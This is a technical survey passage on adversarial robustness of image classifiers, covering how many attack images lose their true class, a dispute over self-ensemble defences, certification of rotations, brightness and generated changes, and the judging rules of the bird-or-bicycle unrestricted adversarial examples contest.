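The fewer real mistakes a network makes, the larger the share of invalid images among its failures, as with the generated sevens. Suppose a new network correctly classifies half of the 1,902 valid images previously counted as failures, while the 727 invalid images still count as failures. The score rises to 83.2%, and the invalid share of failures rises from 27.7% to 43.3%. A network that classified all 1,902 correctly would still score only 92.7%, because the invalid images would count as failures.

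The number of invalid images may also grow as a network comes to rely on the same features as people, because an attacker then has to alter those features to fool the network. This would explain why Gaziv and colleagues could mislead people by attacking adversarially trained networks.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem on unattacked images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the human relabelling of ImageNet by Volkov and colleagues to check the labels of images that classifiers get wrong. About 11% of all images had a wrong label, compared with 28% of those that one ResNet-50 misclassified and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in a group misclassified. Images that every good model misclassifies are therefore a poor place to look for genuine errors unless someone has checked their labels.

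### How reliable is the count of 727?

There were only three judges, all from the team whose network was being tested. They knew the images were altered because the labelling page was headed "Guess the perturbed image!" The page also had a display for their accuracy and their agreement with the network. They could not answer "none of these", so they had to guess when an image was unreadable, though they could mark the guess as low confidence.

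The validity rule probably undercounts invalid images. If one person confidently sees a horse while the other two people and GPT-4 see a dog, the image still counts as a valid horse, though a majority vote would have rejected it. GPT-4's vote could only lower the count of invalid images, because it could supply the second correct answer but could never override a person's vote. The judges also knew CIFAR-10 well, so people less familiar with it might have recognised fewer of the images.

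However, the attack did not cause all of the invalid images. The judges missed more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, which suggests that some were already hard to recognise. A few also had wrong labels. Guo estimates that 0.8% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 test set are wrong, or about 80 images, and a good classifier will tend to be marked wrong on these. Removing such images from the benchmark also makes sense, but they don't show how often an attack changes an image's class. To measure that, the researchers could have counted the images that passed the validity rule before the attack and failed it afterwards.

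The result may also not hold for larger images. CIFAR-10 images are so small that a slight change can hide much of what people use to recognize the object. RobustBench's ImageNet test uses much larger images and a smaller limit of 4/255, and there seems to be no comparable count by human judges for it. In later human studies of robust ImageNet classifiers, Reznik and colleagues used generated images instead of norm-bounded attacks, while Redgrave and Czajka asked people only whether they noticed an alteration.

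### Would corrected labels change the rankings?

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, at 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%, which put it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack scores, so it names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model. These scores all use the original labels.

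The correction for invalid images raised the leading network's score by 5.8 percentage points, about the same as the gap between first and eighth place. If every network's score rose by a similar amount, the order would stay the same. Guo found that the ranking of the top models changed little on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that an earlier model had failed to classify. Of its pictures taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring the models on these pictures with human labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved none of the top ten models by more than two places.

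Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 images from the benchmark, which would favour their own network because it got all of them wrong. Suppose a rival scores 72%, and 700 of its 2,800 failures are invalid. Removing those 700 would raise its score to 77.4%, about two points behind their network's 79.5%. But if the rival correctly classifies 300 of the 727 images when it is attacked itself, removing the 727 instead would leave it with 6,900 correct answers out of 9,273, or 74.4%, about five points behind.

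AutoAttack makes new images for each network it tests, so an image that became unreadable in an attack on one network may remain clear in an attack on another. A fair ranking would therefore need human labels for each network's attack images, or at least for a random sample of them.

### The dispute over self-ensembles

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that examines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. They reported that, without adversarial training, the defence had a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues then published an attack that appeared to reduce the defence's accuracy almost to zero.

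Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that this attack had exceeded the limit of 8/255. The attack worked in rounds, and each round could change the image by up to 8/255 from the previous round's result, when the limit should have applied to the distance from the original image. After four rounds, the largest change was about 30/255, and after all 20 it could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. Anyone who looked at the images would probably have suspected a problem, because the changes were obvious.

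Fort reported that a stronger version of the defence kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against correctly limited attacks, and argued that some of the successful attacks had changed what the images showed. At a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, most of the audience agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. This is much weaker evidence than the count by Bartoldson and colleagues, because it involved two images and the audience chose from a short list of classes, which can greatly increase people's agreement with a network.

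The attackers corrected their program and revised their paper with another group. In the new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) thank Fort for finding the error. Their new attack searches for image changes using a simplified copy of the defence that averages the layers' predictions. It averages over many runs to account for the random noise. On 100 test images from each dataset, the attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They tested the publicly released version of the defence, which Fort considers weaker than the one he tested.

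Zhang and colleagues agree that some of the changes make sense to people, such as one that makes a cat more like a dog, but say that others do not. Neither side asked judges to label the full set of images. Still, changed labels could hardly account for the defence's low score. If 27.7% of its 89 failures on CIFAR-10 were invalid, as in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, its score would rise only from 11% to about 15%. About 82 of the 89 failures would have to be invalid for the score to return to 62%.

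### Scores without a budget

The same correction works for any attack. If a model's robust accuracy is $R$ and a share $u$ of its failures is invalid, removing the invalid images gives

$$R' = \frac{R}{1 - u(1-R)}$$

| Reported robust accuracy | 10% of failures invalid | 30% invalid | 50% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0% | 13.7% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 52.6% | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| 74% | 76.0% | 80.3% | 85.1% |
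| 90% | 90.9% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

The correction still leaves a weak model looking weak. It changes a strong model's score by only a few points, but those points can be a large share of the model's apparent errors. The formula assumes that every answer counted as correct really is correct, which is a riskier assumption for an unrestricted attack.

Researchers can't assume that the 27.7% figure applies to unrestricted attacks. Workers rejected only 11% to 13% of Song and colleagues' digits and under 1% of Poursaeed and colleagues' images, although neither attack had a pixel limit. The studies used different images and voting rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that a tight pixel limit does not always mean fewer invalid images. The rate of invalid images also depends on the model being attacked, and Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an exceptionally robust one.

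A perturbation budget does limit the distortion somewhat. Without one, an attack can replace the main object in every picture, and a perfect classifier would then score 0% by the original labels. A low score under an unrestricted attack is therefore hard to interpret until people have labelled a sample of the images, including some that the model appeared to get right.

Changed labels can also affect a model during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could pass for either a horse or a dog after a typical training attack, limited to 8/255. Adversarial training would still teach the network to answer "horse". An attack with no limit could produce a clear picture of a dog, and if no one checked the images, the network would learn to call it a horse.

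## Which image changes can be certified?

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by running attacks, so a stronger attack can always lower the score. A certificate removes this doubt for a stated set of changes. For a parameterised transformation, the set is a range of parameter values, such as all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. If $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is the image $x$ after a change of size $\alpha$, and $f$ is the model, the certificate proves that

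$$f(\phi(x,\alpha)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in [a,b]$$

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. No attack within the range can push the model's accuracy on the test images below this figure.

Some changes have so few possible values that a computer can try them all. For example, there are only 197 ways to move a picture by whole pixels over a distance of at most eight, including no movement. But an angle can take infinitely many values. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) points out that testing a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° still leaves gaps, such as the one between 30° and 30.00009°, where the model could fail.

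### Bounding every pixel

One way to close the gaps is to work out how dark or bright each pixel can become over a small interval of angles, and then how far those variations can move the model's scores. DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, does this for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its steps and present a faster version, Super-DeepG. For an interval of one degree, the steps are:

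1. Rotate the image by several sample angles within the interval and record the value of each pixel. For each pixel, fit one straight line just below the recorded values and another just above them.
2. Compute a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change as the angle changes.
3. Move the lower line down and the upper line up, far enough to cover the angles between the samples.

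Suppose the gap above the lower line can change by at most 0.2 per degree, and the researcher measures it at the midpoints of ten slices, each 0.1° wide. Every angle is within 0.05° of a midpoint, so the gap is never more than 0.01 below the smallest measured gap. If that smallest gap is 0.002, the gap could be as low as −0.008 elsewhere, so moving the line down by 0.008 puts it at or below the pixel's value at every angle in the interval.

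A program called a verifier then passes these bounds through the network layer by layer to find the lowest score that the correct class could get and the highest score that each other class could get. If the correct class's lowest score is above the highest score of every other class, the answer can't change anywhere in the interval. Otherwise, the image remains uncertified, but the model may still be right at every angle, because the bounds also include pixel combinations that no rotation produces, and the proof may have failed on one of those. *OccRob* (2023), a verifier for partly covered pictures, avoids this ambiguity. The paper describes it as complete, meaning that it finds a proof whenever the model is robust.

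Mohapatra and colleagues use a different device in their method, Semantify-NN. They write the image change itself as extra layers at the front of the network. Shifting the brightness by $b$ and the contrast by $c$, for example, turns a pixel value $x$ into

$$\min(\max((1+c)x+b,\,0),\,1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1), \qquad u = (1+c)x+b$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The enlarged network takes brightness $b$ and contrast $c$ as its inputs, so a tool made for small pixel changes can certify a range of brightness and contrast values instead.

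This keeps track of the fact that all the pixels change together. On one CIFAR-10 network, letting each pixel vary freely within its possible range certified an average hue shift of only 0.2° around the colour wheel. The extra layers, with the range split into parts, raised this to 58°, while a search for errors succeeded at 87° on average. (These averages consider one randomly chosen wrong class per image. A certificate against all nine wrong classes could cover a smaller shift.)

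Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier of this kind certifies a set of pictures in a single pass, it also certifies every blend of them. This is why the range has to be split. For example, an even blend of an upright 1 and the same digit lying on its side is a grey plus sign. To certify all rotations from 0° to 90° in a single pass, the verifier would have to prove that the model classifies the plus sign as a 1.

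In Cohen and colleagues' results, splitting the range of rotations into smaller intervals certified more images. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30° either way, 6° intervals certified 86% of the test images, and 1° intervals certified 98%, which was every image the network classified correctly. With 1° intervals, DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses bounds made of several connected lines. It certified 91% with 6° intervals but took 28 seconds per image, so using more intervals with simpler bounds seems to be the better trade-off.

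Developers can also train networks that are easier to certify. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to run during training, though its bounds are looser. It certified 63% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10° on a network trained for the purpose. When Cohen and colleagues ran it on a network without such training, its certification rate levelled off at 23%, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

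### Voting over random copies

In randomised smoothing, the developer makes many randomly changed copies of a picture, has the classifier label each one, and returns the most common answer. This method doesn't follow bounds through the network, and its certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) developed versions for brightness, contrast, blur, shifts, rotation and scaling.

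Brightness changes are the easiest to certify. Suppose an attacker adds $b$ to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smoothed classifier then adds random shifts that follow a bell curve centred on 0 with spread $\sigma$, so the combined shifts follow the same curve centred on $b$. If $b$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two curves mostly overlap, and each class's share of the votes can't change much.

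Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If class A gets a share $p_A$ of the votes on the original picture, its share on the brightened one is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - b/\sigma\big)$$

The worst case is a classifier that answers A for every shift below some cut-off and never above it. By the same reasoning, a runner-up with share $p_B$ can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + b/\sigma)$. Class A is certain to win as long as its minimum is above the runner-up's maximum, which is true for every shift smaller than the radius

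$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, give this formula for any change whose sizes simply add up. With a spread of 0.3 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives

$$R = \frac{0.3}{2}(1.2816 + 1.2816) \approx 0.38$$

The attacker can brighten or darken the picture by anything below 0.38 without changing the answer. At a shift of 0.3, class A still gets at least 61% of the votes and the runner-up at most 39%. If the vote on the original had been 60 to 40, this limit would be only 0.08.

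A wider spread can increase or reduce the radius. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.6 would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but the copies would be harder to recognise. If class A's share of the votes fell to 70%, with 30% for the runner-up, the radius would be 0.31, smaller than before.

The true vote shares are unknown, so researchers estimate them from a sample and use a cautious lower limit for $p_A$. Li and colleagues work at 99.9% confidence, where 90 votes out of 100 show only that $p_A$ is at least about 0.775. If all the other votes could have gone to one rival, the radius drops to 0.23. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, it returns to 0.38. Li and colleagues use 100,000 copies of each picture for changes such as brightness. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the computation this requires as the method's main difficulty. It also credits smoothing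 with the best certification results because the method works on large networks of any internal design.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) argues that a guarantee that is only probably true is unsuitable for uses such as driverless cars. The objection is fair where an exact proof is available. But the 0.1% is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion about a picture because of an unlucky sample, not the share of brightness levels at which the model fails, and using more copies can reduce that chance further.

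In practice, whether a certificate for brightness changes covers an image file depends on the formula used for the change. Li and colleagues add the same amount to every pixel, with no upper limit. An ordinary image file can't store pixel values above 1, so if the attacker adds 0.38 to a pixel at 0.8, the file records 1 instead of 1.18. Darkening the picture again doesn't restore the lost detail, so two shifts no longer add up exactly, and the certified radius of 0.38 doesn't cover that file. Mohapatra and colleagues include the cut-off by using a minimum and a maximum in their formula.

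### Why rotation is harder

Turning a picture by 15° twice also gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once. When a program rotates a picture, most pixels land between the positions of the grid, so the program interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. A second rotation then takes averages of pixels that have already been averaged.

Because of this, the argument used for brightness does not work for rotation. If the attacker rotates a picture by 15° and the smoothed classifier then rotates it again at random, the resulting copies are not rotations of the original, so the votes on the original no longer bound the votes on the attacked picture.

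Li and colleagues solve this with random pixel noise in place of random rotations. They rotate the picture by a series of angles $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ and hold a vote over noisy copies of each result. Every vote must go to the original answer. The closest of the votes gives a distance $R$, computed with the same formula as before, within which none of these answers can change. They then prove that every angle in the range produces a picture close to one of those already tested:

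$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_{i}\ \|\phi(x,\alpha) - \phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 < R$$

They find an upper limit for the left side by combining a finer series of angles with a limit on how fast the picture can change, much as DeepG does for a single pixel. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 main angles, with 200 finer ones for each interval between them. Only the main angles need a vote, each using up to 10,000 copies. Without the two levels, more than 110,000 angles would need one.

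They also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, because the corners of a rotated picture would otherwise change abruptly. The certificate therefore holds for a classifier whose input excludes the corners.

### Certified accuracies

| Change | Range | Dataset | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±30° | MNIST | Super-DeepG | 98% |
| Rotation | ±50° | MNIST | TSS | 97.4% |
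| Rotation | ±10° | CIFAR-10 | Super-DeepG | 65% |
| Rotation | ±10° | CIFAR-10 | TSS | 70.6% |
| Rotation | ±30° | CIFAR-10 | TSS | 63.6% |
| Rotation | ±5° | TinyImageNet | Super-DeepG | 18% |
| Rotation | ±30° | ImageNet | TSS | 30.4% |
| Scaling | ±30% | ImageNet | TSS | 26.4% |
| Brightness | ±40% | ImageNet | TSS | 70.0% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | ImageNet | TSS | 61.4% |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. The Super-DeepG figures, from April 2026, come from 100 test images each, so the 65% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine percentage points. The TSS figures come from 500 images. The two methods also used different networks, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show that either is better. Overall, the figures show that exact proofs are still difficult for large pictures, where smoothing has given useful guarantees for several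 years.

Certification succeeds most clearly for brightness changes. When Li and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet model with brightness changes of up to 40%, its accuracy fell from 74.4% on ordinary pictures to 18.4%. Their smoothed model is certified to stay at least 70.0% accurate under changes of the same size.

Under the strongest scaling attack tried, the undefended model kept 49.8% accuracy, while the smoothed model kept 36.4% and had certificates for 26.4%. The smoothed model probably did worse partly because it has to recognise pictures through heavy pixel noise. A stronger attack might still bring the undefended model below 26.4%, which the certificates rule out for the smoothed model. But a user who expects only ordinary changes in size would be better off without the defence.

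Smoothing can also help without a proof. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) reports that, for radar images, voting over computer-generated views of the same scene raised accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images. The gain on attacked images was measured against particular attacks, so a new attack could reduce it.

### Changes that only a network can imitate

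Hao and colleagues wanted to certify changes that are harder to analyse, such as pixelation and zoom blur, which looks like a photograph taken while the lens was zooming. They train a network to imitate the change. One part turns the severity setting into a list of numbers, another turns the picture into a second list, and a third draws the altered picture from the sum of the two. Because the severity enters by addition, they can add random noise to the sum and use a version of the smoothing argument. The certified range shrinks as the real change departs further from simple addition.

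On CIFAR-10, this certified 45.3% of images for pixelation and 44.6% for zoom blur, both at severity settings below 0.5, and 25.0% for out-of-focus blur at settings below 5. The out-of-focus figure is close to the highest possible, because the same model was 25.5% accurate when Hao and colleagues attacked it with that blur. Its true accuracy under the worst blur in that range is therefore between 25.0% and 25.5%.

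The imitation is never perfect, and Hao and colleagues reduce the certified range to allow for its error. If the imitation always stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real change, the real range $R_r$ satisfies

$$R_r > R\,(1 - A\varepsilon)$$

where $A$ depends on the imitating network. For a full proof, $\varepsilon$ must hold for every setting in the range. Measuring the error on sample pictures gives a good estimate of it but can miss a rare large error, which is the same problem as testing a million angles.

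### Certificates over generated pictures

Nobody has a formula for how an image changes when a person turns their head or closes their eyes, but a generative model can produce such changes if someone adjusts its latent code, the list of numbers that the model turns into an image.

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), an early version of GenProve, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev certify every picture along a straight line between two codes. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image. The codes in between produce the face at intermediate angles, and the aim is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer, such as "bald", for all of them.

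The method follows the line through the generator and then the classifier. Each layer may bend the line, turning it into a chain of straight segments. Tracking every segment gives an exact answer, but there can be very many of them. Mirman and colleagues therefore replace clusters of short segments with boxes that enclose them, which is faster and keeps any resulting certificate valid.

The same calculation can show how much of the line is safe. In their small example, a box covering 60% of the line lies wholly on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, while the remaining segment crosses it. This proves that the classifier is right on at least 60% of the pictures on the line, but it fails on some of the rest.

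Following a line also avoids blends. A verifier using straight-line bounds on the pixels would have to include the average of the two faces, which is a meaningless double image.

The pictures along the line may not show a turning head. Yuan and colleagues warn that a face's apparent gender may change on the way, or that a line between a picture and a copy rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. Their method, GCert, retrains the generator so that each direction in the latent space gradually changes only one property. They found about 35 such directions for a set of celebrity portraits.

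The tests of gradual change for rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing sampled points along the lines and measured the object's position and shape. All 10,000 checks in each test passed. Changes such as opening someone's eyes had no correct picture to compare with, so the evidence for them is mostly examples that look right.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the allowed changes from pairs of pictures, such as the same room under two kinds of lighting. Their generator $g$ takes a picture $x$ and a code $z$, and the allowed set contains every picture that it can draw from a short enough code:

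$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}$$

A developer can then apply smoothing or adversarial training to $z$ instead of the pixels. With a set learned from 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital damage on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 17.8% to 66.1% at a medium value of $\epsilon$. These accuracies are not certified, but Wong and Kolter also use the learned sets to train models with certificates.

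The set must contain a close match for each real altered picture. This helps it cover the changes in the data, but it doesn't exclude pictures that have lost their class. A generator could meet this requirement and still produce a few rooms that nobody would recognise.

All of these certificates cover only images the generator can produce. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a generator trained on faces with closed eyes, which can't certify a face-recognition system against someone who opens their eyes. They argue that no verification tool offers guarantees for properties it hasn't checked, and that users can add the missing images to the training data. But users can only add changes they have thought of, and an attacker will look for others.

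*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that such a certificate is only as good as its generator, and proposes that people check the changes the generator has learned and the failures the verifier finds. A mathematical proof can therefore still depend on human judges to confirm that it covers the right images.

### A constant answer can be the wrong one

A certificate can guarantee an answer that is no longer correct, as Tramèr and colleagues found with altered digits. A model certified to answer "6" however a 6 is rotated would be wrong when the digit is upside down, because it is then a 9. The proof would still raise the model's certified accuracy, which is measured against the original image's label.

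The ranges that researchers certify can include such cases. Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of ImageNet pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels, in pictures 224 pixels wide. They fill the gap that a shift leaves on one side with a mirror image of the adjacent part of the picture. If a small bird sits near the right edge, a shift of 100 pixels to the right removes it completely. A certificate for that picture would prove that the model still classifies it as "bird" after the bird is gone.

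A researcher can avoid this by certifying only the range of changes over which people keep the original label, though that range allows much more movement for a bird in the middle of the image than for one at the edge.

### Combined and imprecise changes

A model with separate certificates for rotation and brightness may still fail on a picture that is both rotated and darkened. Human thresholds set separately for each change have the same weakness.

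Splitting the ranges to certify a combination of changes takes much longer with each change added. Super-DeepG takes 0.4 seconds to check a digit over 60 intervals of one degree. If brightness also needed 60 intervals, checking all 3,600 combinations at the same speed would take 24 seconds. With eight changes of 60 intervals each, there would be 168 trillion combinations, and checking one digit would take about 35,000 years.

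Smoothing handles mixtures of changes better because it doesn't need to check every combination. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet pictures against a mixture of blur, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% to rotations of up to 30° lowered their certified accuracy on ImageNet only from 30.4% to 26.8%. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) presents another smoothing method that covers several such mixtures. However, each new mixture needs its own analysis.

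Real changes also rarely follow the formula exactly. To allow for an attacker who rotates a picture imprecisely, Li and colleagues added arbitrary pixel changes with a total Euclidean size of 0.05, which lowered certified accuracy only to 26.6%. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, this allowance changes each pixel value by only about 0.03 on a 255-level scale. Rotating the picture with a program that fills in pixels by a different rule would usually exceed it, and so would physically tilting the camera.

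### There is no formula for "still a bird"

A certificate against every unrestricted attack on a bird classifier would have to prove that

$$f(x') = \text{bird} \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that people would call a bird}$$

For a rotation, a computer can calculate every pixel from the angle. Whether an unrestricted image keeps its class depends on what people would say, so neither family of methods has a formula to work from. Bounds on each pixel don't help because a picture of a bird can have any value at any pixel. The bounds would have to run from black to white everywhere, which would admit every possible picture, including pictures of bicycles. Smoothing doesn't work either, because it needs a parameter to vary at random and "being a bird" has no such parameter.

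A second classifier could define the set instead of people, but the verifier would then prove only that the two classifiers agree, and an attacker could look for birds that the second one misses. If the second classifier made no mistakes, the first would be unnecessary.

Faster verifiers and larger computers will extend the ranges in the table, but they can't supply the missing specification. Wong and Kolter make a similar point about robustness to real-world changes in general, which they say is often "virtually impossible to write down" as equations. The missing specification also explains how Song and colleagues could fool certified digit classifiers without contradicting the proofs, since their digits lay outside the set that the proofs covered.

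### The case for certifying specific changes

A developer may reply that a useful guarantee doesn't have to cover everything. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, when small rotations and changes of scale are normal. The engineers can list the changes they expect, measure how large they get and try to certify each one, without defining every picture that a pilot would recognise as a runway.

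Certificates can help against attackers too. Rotating or darkening a picture takes no knowledge of machine learning, so a proof of robustness to these changes permanently rules out some of the easiest attacks, whereas a defence that has only been tested may fail against the next attack. Some published unrestricted attacks are also simple enough to certify in principle. SemAdv, one of the attacks in the SCOOTER study, shifts a picture's hue and saturation, and Mohapatra and colleagues already certify each of these separately. The attacks in that study that recolour separate regions or redraw the picture with a diffusion model can't be described with so few parameters.

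The reply is therefore convincing when the changes come from weather, cameras or the movement of an aircraft. It is weaker when an attacker chooses the change, because the attacker can use one that the developer never certified. Even for changes on the developer's list, most pictures may lack protection. At the certified accuracy of 30.4% for ImageNet rotations, about seven in ten test pictures have no guarantee of a correct answer.

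## How did open contests decide which attacks counted?

Researchers who test their own attack usually choose the judges and the voting rule. In an open contest, attackers and defenders compete for money, so whoever loses has a reason to dispute what a picture shows. The most detailed rules for settling such disputes come from the bird-or-bicycle contest, officially the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge. Brown and Olsson announced it for a team from Google and OpenAI in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018).

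### One mistake breaks a defence

Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its code and parameters, and could send in any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and generated images. An attack counted if all the judges were sure that the picture showed one class and the model named the other, and one such picture was enough to break the defence.

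Brown and colleagues picked this task because people find it easy and modern models can classify every ordinary test photograph correctly. They also wanted a task that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. Otherwise they would have had to require entries to use machine learning, and they expected the best entries to cluster at the edge of any definition of it.

A model that always abstains never makes a mistake, so each defence first had to pass a test on a private set of clean photographs. The proposal's main text requires 80% accuracy on this test, but its appendix requires perfect accuracy on 80% of the set. With 1,000 photographs, the first version would allow 200 wrong answers, while the second would allow 200 abstentions but no wrong answers. The second version fits the aim of the contest much better.

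Defences also had to withstand all previously submitted attack images. They had to process at least one image per minute on a graphics processor, which allows very slow methods.

Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days, although the organisers had not yet decided the amount. The 90 days would begin when someone "staked" the defence by putting up a small prize for breaking it. A review board of researchers would stake the most promising defences every few weeks. A team could also stake its own defence, and would get its money back only if nobody broke the defence.

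The other half was for attackers. Every Friday night, the organisers would collect the week's attack images, publish them and send them to the judges. If several teams broke the same defence in one week, they would share the prize.

### What the judges had to answer

At least three people would look at each attack image. They would first answer separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. For each question, they could choose a definite yes, an unsure yes, an unsure no or a definite no. Judges were to give a definite answer only if they were confident that no other judge would guess the opposite.

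Under this wording, people must name what they see and also predict whether others would disagree. A birdwatcher who recognises a swift in a dark smudge against the sky should still answer "not sure" if other people could take it for something else. Three judges who follow the instruction can therefore reject pictures that a much larger group would disagree about.

The judges first said whether a picture contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, counting drawings and toys. A photograph of a real pigeon in front of a shop sign with a painted bicycle would fail, because the judges couldn't say that it definitely contained no bicycle. The judges then marked the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and said whether it was complete, unobstructed and real. The organisers would accept a picture only if every judge gave a definite yes for one class and a definite no for the other, and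 the object met the remaining conditions.

The condition that the object must take up at least half of the image is unclear for bicycles. A bicycle is mostly thin tubes and spokes with gaps between them, so its pixels would rarely cover half of an image. The organisers presumably meant the area inside the bicycle's outline, but they didn't specify this in the instructions.

The rules that make a verdict hard to dispute also exclude many of the images that classifiers are used on. A cyclist's legs hide part of the frame, so a strict judge would reject almost every image of someone riding a bicycle. The two classes, bird and bicycle, are also so different that a winning model might still confuse a lizard with a chameleon, or one kind of bird with another.

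### Appeals and repeated attempts

A defender who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to the review board, which would either ask more people to label it or decide the case itself. Attackers could appeal a rejection only in exceptional cases. Brown and colleagues expected attackers to find it easier to upload a similar image for judging.

Repeated uploads weaken the unanimity rule. If each judge has a 58% chance of giving definite answers about a rather unclear picture, all three will do so about one time in five. Each team could submit up to ten attacks a day, and if it sent ten slightly different copies to separate panels, at least one would get through 89% of the time. The defender's right to appeal is therefore essential, because the judges alone would eventually accept some unclear pictures.

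The organisers also planned for judges rejecting valid images by mistake. Before awarding the 90-day prize, the board would examine every attack image and confirm that those the judges had rejected were invalid. This could be a lot of work, since a single team could submit 900 images in 90 days.

The organisers promised to publish every image with each judge's answers, identifying judges only by anonymous numbers. The board would explain publicly whenever it overruled the judges. Its members could not win prizes and would stay out of decisions about close colleagues.

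### Could a defence win by abstaining on anything unusual?

The abstention rule would let a defender build a model that answers only on photographs resembling the private test set and abstains on everything else. Such a model might remain unbroken for 90 days but be useless on photographs from a new camera.

The organisers explicitly allowed models to abstain on every attack image, because a system that detects its own uncertainty can do something safe instead of guessing. Their example is a home assistant that interprets its owner's speech as a request to text a private message to someone. It can ask for confirmation if its confidence in the name is low, but a confident mistake sends the message to the wrong person. To discourage defenders from tailoring a model to the test photographs, the organisers kept the photographs private and reserved the right to run further tests.

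The strategy is also hard to carry out. An attacker with full access to the model can start from a photograph that the model classifies correctly and alter it gradually, looking for a version that the model misclassifies without abstaining. The defender would need a detector of unusual images that can withstand this search, unlike the one Borji tested.

Still, refusing to answer can do harm. Under the opposite rule in another contest from that year, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), any legitimate input that a model failed to classify counted as a successful attack. That rule suits a system that must always act, such as a car at a junction, while Brown and colleagues' rule suits one that can hand difficult cases to a person, provided that attackers can't overwhelm that person with pictures.

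### A perfect score in the warm-up

Before opening the full contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One tried a grid of rotations and shifts. Another, SPSA, made small pixel changes and estimated which ones would help from how the model's probabilities changed. The boundary attack used only the model's final answers to move the picture along the border between "bird" and "bicycle". The scoreboard gave accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning the model answered on 80% of the pictures.

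| Model | Clean photos | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li, January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Organisers' network trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Organisers' network trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

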